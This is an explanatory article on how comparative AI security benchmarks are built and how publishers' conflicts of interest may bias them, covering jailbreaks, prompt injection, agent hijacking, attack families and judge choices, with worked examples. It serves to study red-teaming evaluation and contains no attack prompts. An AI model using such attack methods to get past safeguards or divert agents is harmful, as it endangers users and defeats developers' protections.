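# Conflicts of interest and method in published security comparisons of AI models

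## What a comparative security benchmark is and who publishes them

A comparative security benchmark is a test that subjects AI models from several developers to attacks so that their scores can be published side by side. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results often appear as a leaderboard, a ranked table on a public web page. The publishers include companies that sell security products, non-profits, universities and government institutes. A typical finding comes from a 2025 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. Its testers sent overtly malicious requests to R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and to several American models, using a common attack technique each time. The DeepSeek model responded to 94% of the requests and the American reference models to 8%.

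These tests measure the strength of a model's safeguards, meaning everything a developer uses to stop misuse: training that teaches the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to get a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. Prompt injection is an attack by someone other than the user, who plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. It matters most for agents, models that can act by themselves, for instance by sending messages or running code. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, calls this attack agent hijacking and gives the theft of a user's sensitive data as one possible outcome.

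### Hacking tests and red teaming

Readers easily confuse these benchmarks with tests of how well a model hacks or finds bugs, partly because one document can contain both. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, includes both kinds of test for a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. To measure hacking skill, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and its American rivals known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser, and scored how powerful an attack each could build. It used versions of the American models with their outer layers of safeguards switched off, since refusals would have hidden what the models can do. It switched those layers back on for the safeguards tests, to match what the public gets. A high score on the hacking tests means the model is a capable attacker, while a high compliance rate on the safeguards tests means its safeguards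 are weak.

Confusing the two can lead readers to the opposite conclusion from the one a result supports. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested how far another Chinese model could get in carrying out a simulated attack on a company network. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored lower because it was less capable at hacking. The same assessment found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a reader looking for a safety ranking would be wrong to take the low score as good news about its defences.

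Private red teaming is the other practice closely related to benchmarking. A red team attacks a system, usually on behalf of the company that built it, to find flaws before somebody else does. A single working attack counts as a success, and the team doesn't need to know how often it would work or whether it would also work on a competitor's model. The findings mostly stay private. In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) pointed out that outsiders cannot corroborate the pre-release tests that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have run for Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, attacks from red teaming can be reused in a benchmark. One of the five tests in HELM Safety consists of 38,961 attacks from an earlier red-teaming exercise. A publisher can send the same attacks to every model and compare the failure rates.

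### From request to rank

Suppose a publisher wants to compare two invented models, Alder and Birch. It first writes ten harmful requests, all about breaking into computer networks. A harmful request is what the attacker wants from the model, before any attack technique is added. In writing the requests, the publisher decides which harms count and how explicit each request is about its purpose. The second decision matters because many questions about hacking come from people who defend networks for a living. CAISI gave each of the 30 requests in its cyber set a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose. Results on vaguer requests would partly reflect where each developer draws the line on legitimate work.

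Then the publisher picks the attacks, which are grouped into families that share a mechanism. A single-turn attack puts everything into one message, a multi-turn attack works through a conversation, and an encoded attack disguises the text of the request. Our publisher takes one single-turn and one multi-turn attack. Both are static, meaning fixed in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the target's replies, which generally costs more to run. In CAISI's hijacking tests, none of the publicly available static attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, which on its own would have suggested a perfect defence. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 held out for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

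Some comparisons do little to disguise their harmful requests. HarmBench, a well-known collection of such requests, originally came with 16 attack methods for disguising them. HELM Safety uses the collection but sends each request directly, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, so its HarmBench score mainly measures how often a model refuses undisguised requests. That is useful, but an attacker who is refused will probably try something else.

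The choice of attacks to test depends on the threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. A state laboratory and a teenager with a chatbot subscription, for example, belong in different threat models. For open-weight models, access can matter more than the other factors, because someone who runs the model on their own machine can remove its refusals entirely. CAISI therefore presents its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

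The third step is to fix which version of each model is tested, through which service, and with which safeguards on. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced Cisco's leaderboard, describe testing models without additional guardrails. They concede that some cloud services apply filters nobody can switch off, so those scores reflect both the model and the filter. *Independent, Real-World LLM Security Benchmark*, from the security company Lakera, tests every model with weak, medium and strong versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any user arrives. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that results through Z.ai's service might differ, especially for security. Two tables may therefore list the same model tested with quite different safeguards.

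Next the publisher runs the attacks, allowing one try for each, and has to report that number. Models do not give the same reply every time, so an attacker with ten tries will usually do better than an attacker with one. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which whoever is judging decides that an attack succeeded within a stated number of tries. An ASR is hard to interpret without the number of tries.

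A judge then decides whether each reply counts as a successful attack. The judge can be a person, but with thousands of replies it is nearly always a program, often another language model. At its launch, HELM Safety averaged the verdicts of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which were also among the 24 models under test. The publisher chooses both the judge and the rule it applies. Say the multi-turn attack gets Alder to comply with seven requests, but two of the replies are too vague to be useful. The judge will count seven successful attacks if the rule requires only compliance, but five if it requires usable detail.

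Under the looser rule the results come out as follows, and lower is better throughout.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn attack succeeds | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Multi-turn attack succeeds | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Mean of the two rates | 45% | 40% |
| Requests on which at least one attack succeeds | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The publisher then combines the two rates into one score. If it takes the mean, as Cisco does with its single-turn and multi-turn results, Birch is the more secure model. It could instead count the requests on which at least one attack succeeded, which suits an attacker who is willing to try both. Alder does better by this count because its two single-turn failures are on requests where the multi-turn attack also succeeded, while Birch's failures are on eight separate requests. Alder also does better on the mean if the stricter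 judge marks the replies and finds all of Birch's detailed enough to count, because Alder's figure then drops to 35%. Each method is reasonable, but they measure slightly different things, and a reader who sees only the final ranking can't tell which one the publisher meant to measure.

The last step is to rank the models. By the mean, Birch ranks first with 8 successful attacks out of 20 and Alder second with 9, a difference of one reply. The publisher can print the order alone, add margins of error, or sort the models into bands or letter grades, which would quite likely put Birch and Alder in the same group.

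A security score alone does not show over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused every request would get the highest security score but be useless. Some publishers test for over-refusal separately. HELM Safety includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer, which means stopping a program. Scale AI, a data company that publishes its own leaderboard, pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one.

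Some comparisons count universal jailbreaks instead of averaging over all results. A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyber. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the ranking by the research non-profit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if its ASR is above 75%. Alder's worst result, seven out of ten, is just below that threshold, and neither invented model would have any universal jailbreaks on this measure.

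Because publishers have this much discretion, their stake in the result matters. A conflict of interest is a stake that gives a publisher reason to prefer one result, whether or not it changes the result. Several of the companies that publish these tables also sell protection against the attacks they measure, and the ranked developers, the companies whose models are compared, want to do well. A test is independent if no one who gains from its result controls or influences the people who design, run and publish it.

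### Current publishers

The comparisons vary widely in how current they are. F5, which sells application security, publishes two scores. According to F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* page, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) covers common jailbreaks and prompt injections, and the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) covers multi-step attacks on agents. In February, F5 (2026) promised monthly updates, and the top ten now includes models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5. Cisco (2026) says it updates its leaderboard on a rolling basis. Lakera's index looks much older, since the newest of its 14 models is Claude Sonnet 4.

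RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance announced in August 2025, covers more than security. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) lists six areas for grading, including security, privacy and a model's reputation. *Introducing RiskRubric* (Harmonic Security, 2025) names Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma as partners in building it.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for the AI industry, is a borderline case. It grades each system twice, once on plain harmful requests and once under attack, and reports the drop between the two. But its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* withholds the names of all 39 systems, so nobody can use it to choose between products. MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. That February it instead released version 0.7, which MLCommons (2026) described as a taxonomy of attacks and explicitly not a benchmark release. Its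 website lists the 0.5 draft as its jailbreak benchmark.

Stanford has continued to update HELM Safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists version 1.16.0 as released in October 2025, and version 1.17.0 has followed. The two government institutes publish occasional reports and talks. Kaiyom and colleagues noted in 2024 that the British institute had reported results for five models without naming them. Davies, one of its researchers, reported results in *State of Jailbreaks* as the working time needed to find a jailbreak, which was about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

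| Publisher | Type of body | What it tests | Form of result | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Research non-profit | Jailbreaks for weapons and cyber misuse | Number of universal jailbreaks; estimated dollars to find one | July 2026, Timm and colleagues |
| Cisco | Networking and security company | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks, no added guardrails | Percentage resisted, in four bands | Rolling updates, Cisco |
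| F5 (CASI and ARS) | Application security company | Jailbreaks and prompt injection; attacks on agents | Two scores and a top ten | Live, updated monthly, F5 Labs |
| Lakera | AI security company | Direct and indirect attacks under three strengths of system prompt | Risk score, lower is better | Undated, models up to Claude Sonnet 4, Lakera |
| Cloud Security Alliance (RiskRubric) | Industry association, with security firms | Six areas, including security | Letter grades, A to F | Launched August 2025, Sima |
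| MLCommons (AILuminate Jailbreak) | Industry consortium | Harmful requests with and without known jailbreaks | Five grades, systems unnamed | Version 0.5, a draft, MLCommons |
| Stanford (HELM Safety) | University | Harmful requests, social bias, over-refusal | Average from 0 to 1 | Version 1.17.0, 81 models, Stanford AIMS |
| CAISI | US government | Agent hijacking and jailbreaks | ASR; share of requests fully answered | GLM-5.2 report, July 2026, CAISI |
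| UK AISI | UK government | Universal jailbreaks | Time needed to find one | Undated talk, Davies |

### Why buyers want them

Developers publish their own safety results, but buyers can seldom compare them across companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, says that AI companies usually compare a model with its previous version. That shows customers whether the model has improved, but not whether a rival's is better. FAR.AI was presenting its own alternative, but other sources support the complaint. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for agent security or safeguards. Kaiyom and colleagues cited a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used in evaluations of state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Two developers can each report results from a respectable set of tests with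 almost none in common.

Demand for these comparisons comes largely from the people who approve purchases. Sima, who chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety initiative, describes engineering teams that mix general-purpose models with dozens of specialist ones, and security chiefs who must decide whether to trust each model with company data and customers. Approvals pile up and decisions become guesswork. A company could in principle test every model itself, but to match what RiskRubric promised at launch, it would have to send at least 1,200 prompts to each of more than 40 models, judge the replies, and repeat this every month.

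## What counts as a conflict of interest

A buyer who can't run security tests on AI models has to rely on somebody else's, and most of the organisations that offer them stand to gain or lose by the outcome. Medicine has worked on this problem longer than the AI industry has, because drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs. In the US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a committee on medical research and practice defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one.

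For someone who ranks AI models, the primary interest is to report accurately how well each model resists attack. Secondary interests include sales, fees, shares, career advancement and favours to friends. The committee regards most of these as legitimate and objects only when they outweigh the primary interest. It concentrates on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, and does not claim that money corrupts people more than ambition does. It also holds that a conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so saying that Cisco has one describes the company's situation without accusing anyone who works there.

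Suppose the publisher of the Alder and Birch table from the previous section owns shares in Birch's developer. It has a conflict of interest from the day it buys the shares, even if its table is accurate. If it then leaves out the tests on which Birch does badly, the table is biased, because the result differs from what a fair test would have found. A publisher with no shares could still produce a wrong table through incompetence, for example by using a judge that can't read French and counts every French reply as a refusal. That table could be further from the truth than the shareholder's, but there is no particular reason to expect the errors to help the publisher.

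Views are harder to separate from conflicts of interest. A researcher who believes that open-weight models are dangerous may test them more harshly than closed ones, which would be bias. But everyone who works on AI security has opinions about it, and opinions can't be sold like shares. A view starts to become a conflict when the researcher's grants or reputation depend on its being right, because the committee counts professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests.

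Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies judge how likely undue influence is by the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. They judge the possible harm by what is at risk, how many decisions depend on the result, and whether anyone holds the person to account. Publishers of comparative benchmarks choose the requests, the attacks, the judge and the scoring rule, and this discretion makes undue influence more likely. Trials submitted to the US drug regulator usually need some independent oversight of such choices, but no regulator requires it for leaderboards.

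### The parts of independence

Publishers use the word "independent" freely, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Lakera uses it for its index, FAR.AI uses it for its leaderboard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and Scale AI used it for the whole company just after selling 49% of itself to Meta. It helps to ask about money, ownership, governance, access and publication separately.

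Auditors inspect a developer's private information, so they need stricter rules than most leaderboards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose such rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors' payment not to depend on the findings, and they don't want an auditing firm to rely heavily on one client. Other industries typically limit one client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. They would also bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other members of the team hold them if they disclose it. So many experts own such shares that a complete ban might leave too few people to do the work.

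Governance concerns who can direct or remove the testers. Brundage and colleagues do not accept a company's internal audit department as independent, even if it has some freedom from the product teams. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. Access concerns whether testers need a developer's goodwill to use the model. Control over publication concerns who decides what to test, when the results appear and which of them stay private. Brundage and colleagues find that when outside assessors use non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

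Some of the authors have a stake in this because they work for METR or Apollo Research, which test models for developers and might get more work if audits became routine. This stake is no reason to reject their list, which borrows heavily from the rules for financial auditors, but it shows how few people in the field have no ties to declare.

A publisher can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. For example, a university that sells nothing may still depend on a developer for early access to models, while a company with products to sell can test models through an ordinary paid account without anyone's permission.

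### Companies that sell protection

A company that sells filters or red-team services gains when buyers believe that no model is safe by itself. Digiworld's *F5 launches AI security leaderboards for model risk assessment* describes the leaderboards as a complement to F5's AI Guardrails and AI Red Team tools. F5's index comes from CalypsoAI, a security company now part of F5. CalypsoAI (2025) introduced its leaderboards by claiming to have proven that the world's major AI models are vulnerable. It showed the ten best models to everyone and kept the rest for users of its red-teaming product, who could also see each model's weaknesses and how to reduce the risk.

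Lakera says that the experts behind its index also built its products, Lakera Guard and Lakera Red, and it invites readers of the rankings to ask for a custom assessment. Eleven of the 14 models in the index have risk scores above 0.65, and the best has 0.31. Cisco is more restrained, in that Sambamoorthy and colleagues mention no Cisco product for sale, though they advise companies to add further protection to whatever model they choose.

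This stake favours low security scores for every model, but not necessarily any particular order. Suppose a seller adds a third attack to the Alder and Birch test, and it succeeds on nine of ten requests against each model. Alder's mean rises from 45% to 60% and Birch's from 40% to about 57%. Birch is still ahead, but both now look as if they need help. The order could change if the new attack worked better on one of them, but the seller has no obvious reason to prefer either model.

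CalypsoAI did something like this in August 2025, when it used AI agents to generate a new set of 10,000 attack prompts. The average score across the models it tested fell by 12.5%. A conscientious tester would also look for stronger attacks, since real attackers do, so the drop is compatible with both good practice and a sales motive. The scores also haven't always moved in the direction that suits a seller. Two months earlier, CalypsoAI had reported a rise of about 7% and welcomed it.

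F5's *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the July report on the same index, covers 55 models. Scores among the latest flagships range from 16.25 for Grok 4.3 to 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5, and a score of 93 is hard to reconcile with a plan to make every model look weak. F5 also argues that its index measures something real, because the models at the top of it also did best in a study of a new jailbreak on 26 models. That agreement is some evidence, although F5 had added the same jailbreak to its own tests that month. But it mainly supports the order of the models, which F5's stake hardly affects, and is much weaker evidence about whether the scores as a whole are too low. F5 still used the result as a sales point, noting that even the most resistant model gave way 35% of the time and calling that no basis for anyone to build on.

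Cisco answers the suspicion partly through its method. Sambamoorthy and colleagues describe their tests as fair and unbiased because every model runs without added guardrails, which gives all the developers the same starting point. That is a sensible way to compare models. Whatever Cisco's motives, though, the scores leave out protection that many real products have, and leaving it out doesn't hurt a company that sells guardrails.

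A company that sells the comparison itself has only a limited interest in low scores. SplxAI (2025) offered its model benchmarks only to customers on its Professional and Enterprise plans, to help them find out which models are safe to use. If every model did equally badly, few people would pay to learn which one to pick. Such a company needs the models to differ, and the differences to change often enough that customers renew.

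### Developers that test their rivals

A developer that compares its own model with its competitors' has a direct stake in the ranking because it wants to come first. Some of these comparisons appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop on outside evaluations that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves. A developer that also grades its rivals has another advantage, because it knows its own model thoroughly, including the settings in which it does best, but knows the others only as a customer does.

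A developer can benefit without publishing false numbers. Alder's developer could run both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, publish only the single-turn results, and correctly report that attackers succeed 20% of the time against Alder and 40% of the time against Birch. Readers couldn't tell that Alder does much worse in longer conversations.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. This arrangement presumably discourages unfair tests, since each company can retaliate, but it also gives both a reason to be lenient. Neither gains much from looking hard for a weakness that its own models share. Such an exchange may therefore reduce the incentive to skew the ranking between the two companies while making both look better compared with companies that took no part.

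Sometimes a company has conflicting interests in a result. In June 2026, as F5 recounts, researchers at Amazon showed that a jailbreak could get Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to identify a small number of known software flaws. The US Commerce Department responded by suspending access to the model and lifted the order 18 days later. Amazon builds competing models but is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it would have been hard to predict the result from Amazon's interests alone.

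### Customers, owners and shared officers

Conflicts of interest are more complicated when the publisher is a separate company that a ranked developer owns or buys from. Promptfoo makes a tool for attacking AI applications to find their weaknesses, which more than 350,000 developers have used. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Promptfoo had also published assessments of other companies' models, and its *Foundation Model Security Reports* include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Microsoft's Phi 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Promptfoo's *Complete AI model security* offers side-by-side tests to identify the most secure model for a customer's needs, and lists Anthropic and Microsoft among the company's users.

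OpenAI thus owns a tool that buyers can use to compare OpenAI with its competitors, and the company has an interest in where it ranks. The reports on Google, Microsoft and DeepSeek date from before the purchase, so they are not evidence for or against OpenAI's influence. When Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, announced the sale in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they promised that the tool would remain open source and continue to support many providers. Promptfoo still uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code.

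Open code is a fairly good answer to the suspicion that the tests are rigged, because a competitor could read it and point out the problem. It gives less assurance about future tests, because OpenAI pays the people who decide which attacks to add next and which run by default, and the code shows only the attacks that somebody wrote.

More of Scale AI's ties are on record. It sells data for training models and also ranks models. Its announcement *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) presented the company as a third-party evaluator with private datasets that developers couldn't game. A year later, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta but was to stay on Scale's board. Scale said the deal would substantially expand its business with Meta.

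Scale's new chief executive, Jason Droege, responded almost at once. Newsio's *Scale AI not winding down following Meta deal* (2025) quotes him as writing that Scale "remains, unequivocally, an independent company," and reports that Meta would have no voting power. In Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), he added that Meta, a customer since 2019, had no preferential access. His case is strongest on governance, because a shareholder without votes can't simply give orders, though a Meta employee was to have a seat on the board. His reply does little to show that Scale is independent in money or ownership, since nobody disputes that Meta is a large customer and owns almost half the company.

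Scale could also favour its customers without intending to. A company that sells training data and writes tests may use similar experts and habits for both. Its tests would then resemble its customers' training data more than other developers' training data. This worry applies to every developer that buys from Scale, and it would exist even if Meta had never invested.

Scale Labs currently ranks Meta's Muse Spark third on MultiChallenge, a general test, behind models from OpenAI and Google. That is mild evidence against favouritism, although nobody knows where a publisher without Meta's money would have ranked it. On FORTRESS, Scale's test of safeguards in areas including weapons, terrorism and financial crime, the three best risk scores are 5.78, 8.24 and 9.48, where lower is better. The margins of error overlap between first and second place, and between second and third. A publisher that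 wanted to help a model near the top might therefore only need to judge a few doubtful replies leniently.

Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale hired Francis deSouza as chief executive in July 2026. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and president of its security products business, so Scale's leadership has past ties to a second developer in the rankings. A former job usually matters less than a current shareholding, but waiting periods are meant to address conflicts from former jobs.

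One person can link two organisations even if neither buys anything from the other. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company that organises contests to break models from several developers, and joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A director is supposed to look after the company's interests, so this tie could bias any ranking Gray Swan produces in OpenAI's favour. The National Academies treat a long and close relationship, such as a continuing seat on a company's board, as riskier than an occasional fee. How serious the conflict is also depends on how much discretion Kolter has over the comparison. It would be severe if he chose the attacks or settled disputed results in a comparison that included OpenAI, and much less serious if other people did that and he stayed out of it.

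### Permission and early access

A tester can depend on a developer without taking its money. Developers may give outsiders only limited access to a model, or none before release, and a tester who wants more has to ask. Such limits can keep a model out of a ranking as effectively as a refusal would. CalypsoAI had to leave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro out of one edition in 2025 because Google allowed only two requests a minute. The model was still in beta, and there is no sign that Google was trying to avoid the test.

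Testers who want access before release face a more personal pressure. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may still believe that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable finding. Nobody at the developer has to say so. This pressure pushes scores up, whereas a company selling protection has an interest in lower scores. It also affects the ranking if only some developers grant early access, because a tester has more to lose by embarrassing those that do.

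OpenAI, which develops models itself, calls independent, trusted third-party evaluations critical to safety and recommends ways to design them. Its advice may well be good, because it knows a lot about how tests go wrong, but its own models will be among those scored. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria for success instead of checking the ones a company has picked.

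### Governments that test a rival's models

CAISI has no products or shareholders, but it is part of the US government, which is openly competing with China over AI. Its parent agency, NIST, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose jobs include promoting American industry. If this affects the results, it should favour American models over Chinese ones, but not one American company over another.

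CAISI's findings do favor the American models. DeepSeek's model gave in to attacks far more often than the American ones, GLM-5.2 was easier to hijack than the closed American models, and Kimi K3 was worse at hacking. The Chinese models therefore looked both less secure and less capable. An American official would like that result best, but it may also be accurate.

The gap in the DeepSeek result, 94% against 8%, is too large for a slightly partial judge to explain. Scale's *FORTRESS* (2025) found something similar with different requests. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst risk score, 78.05, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69. Scale is also American, so this isn't a fully neutral check, but its known ties are to Meta and its other customers. CAISI also reported results that a propagandist would have left out, such as that every public static attack it tried on GLM-5.2 failed.

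A publisher can make either Chinese or American models look stronger by choosing which ones to compare, even if every score is accurate. In F5's July scores, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 has 46.58, about half the score of Claude Sonnet 5, but Grok 4.3, from the American company xAI, has only 16.25. GLM-5.2 therefore looks weak in a comparison with Claude and strong in one with Grok.

The government's interests do not always favour American companies, because its security interests may conflict with its industrial ones. The Commerce Department, for example, suspended access to Claude Fable 5, which did Anthropic considerable harm.

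### Whether a stake is a reason to discount a result

Critics often pass straight from "the publisher has a stake" to "so ignore the table." The argument needs several more steps, and it is easier to assess with all of them written out:

1. The publisher gains from one result more than from another.
2. People who gain from a result are more likely to produce it, whether or not they mean to.
3. The publisher has enough discretion over the test to change the result.
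4. Readers can't detect or correct the change from what the publisher has released.
5. So readers should give the result less weight than the same result from a publisher with no stake.

The claim about the publisher's gain has to concern the same result that the table reports. Lakera's products give it a reason to prefer high risk scores, but that is no reason to doubt that Claude Sonnet 4 did better than GPT-4o in its test. The claim about human behaviour rests on what the National Academies call common experience and social science research, and the size of the effect is a separate empirical question. The publisher of a leaderboard usually does have discretion. The remaining question is whether readers can check the publisher's work.

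The conclusion also means only that readers should give the result less weight. In an invented example, a reader thinks Alder and Birch are equally likely to be the more secure model. A publisher with no stake gets the order right 80% of the time, so when it puts Birch first, the reader should be 80% confident that Birch is more secure. A second publisher owns shares in Birch's developer. It puts Birch first 90% of the time when Birch is more secure, but also 50% of the time when Alder is. When this publisher puts Birch first, the reader should be about 64% confident (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5)), which is still higher than the 50% they started with.

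If the shareholder puts Alder first, against its own interest, the reader should be about 83% confident in Alder (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)), slightly more than if the publisher with no stake had done so. A stake therefore makes a result less convincing when it suits the publisher and more convincing when it doesn't. This is why F5's high score for Claude Sonnet 5 is more persuasive than its low scores, at least as evidence about how secure models are in general.

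*FORTRESS* is a good test of the step about checking, because Scale has a stake and has released part of its data. Scale Labs says the benchmark has over 1,010 prompts, of which 500 are public. A buyer who suspects that Scale has favoured Meta can run the public prompts on Meta's model and its competitors and see whether the ranking holds. If it does, the step fails for that half of the benchmark, and the buyer has little reason to discount the result. The argument still applies to the private half, because buyers can't check those results. Scale does have a respectable reason to keep those prompts private, since developers could otherwise train their models on them.

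Open data also can't show which prompts Scale considered and rejected, and it helps only if someone checks it. Some researchers ask the public to judge their results and ignore their finances. The National Academies respond that most readers can't judge the results, and those who can may not do so until the harm is done. Much like a patient, a security chief who has to approve a model this month may be unable to judge the results or to wait for someone who can.

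The British AI Security Institute is closer to the opposite case. It sells no protection and no developer owns it, although it benefits from developers' cooperation. Yet it has published results without naming the models, and it reports how long it takes to find a jailbreak without publishing the jailbreak. There are good reasons to keep such details private. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible and let others replicate their work where feasible. But the Canadian institute also accepts, according to the British institute's summary, that evaluators may withhold weapons data and jailbreak details to prevent misuse.

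The institute gains little from one result over another, so there is little reason to suspect a conflict of interest here. But because its methods are secret, readers can't check whether the requests were sensible or the judge worked. If the institute had made the mistake with the French replies, nobody outside would know. This secrecy is a reason for caution separate from any conflict of interest, since a publisher with no stake in the result can still make ordinary mistakes.

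A result from a conflicted publisher probably deserves less trust until somebody without a stake has repeated it on the public data. Even if the result is accurate, people may not believe it because of the conflict, which is why the National Academies treat public confidence as a separate purpose of conflict-of-interest rules. Even if Scale's rankings were entirely fair to Meta's competitors, those competitors could still easily dismiss a table in which they lost.

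## Whether interests change published results, and what limits their effect

How much a reader should discount a table whose publisher has a conflict of interest depends on how much such conflicts usually change results. The best figures come from medicine. In 2017 Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues pooled 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Each paper compared studies run or funded by the maker of a drug or device with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

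Studies sponsored by a product's maker were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. By the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored by its maker would too, though the margin of error allows for roughly 59 to 69. Cochrane rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate in quality and for the second as low. Only four papers looked at harmful effects, and their margin of error is too wide to support any conclusion.

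The hypothetical shareholder in the previous section ranked its own company's model first 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the publisher with no stake. That ratio of 1.4 is slightly higher than the average drug company's.

Cochrane did not find that manufacturers run sloppier trials, which would have been the obvious explanation. It found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

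Cochrane concludes that the bias comes from something the standard quality checks don't catch. One possible source is the choice of comparison drug. A company can test its drug against a weak alternative, or against a good one at too low a dose, in a trial that passes every check.

A gap could also appear even if every trial were fair, because sponsors were not assigned to trials at random and companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reduces this problem a little by comparing only trials that had some industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) where industry paid for everything, and in 85 of 106 (80%) where it shared the cost. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, since doctors presumably cite trials of drugs that work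 more often. Companies could also still be reserving their most promising drugs for the trials they fund alone.

The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. A likely reason is that a company wants accurate results before it decides whether to pay for expensive human trials. An AI developer has a similar incentive when it tests a model for its own engineers, but a different one when it prepares a table for launch day.

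### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of an AI leaderboard. It analysed about two million contests between 243 models from 42 providers on Chatbot Arena, which measures how much people like a model's answers, not security. In each contest, a user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom.

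"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers privately tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting those on the site's image leaderboard. Google tested 10, and academic labs tested none.

A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest rating can raise its published rating without improving the model. Because only a limited number of people vote, each measured rating reflects the model's true strength plus some luck. If the versions are equally good, the highest rating belongs to the luckiest one, and on average it is higher than the rating a single test would give.

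Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names, without telling the site that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

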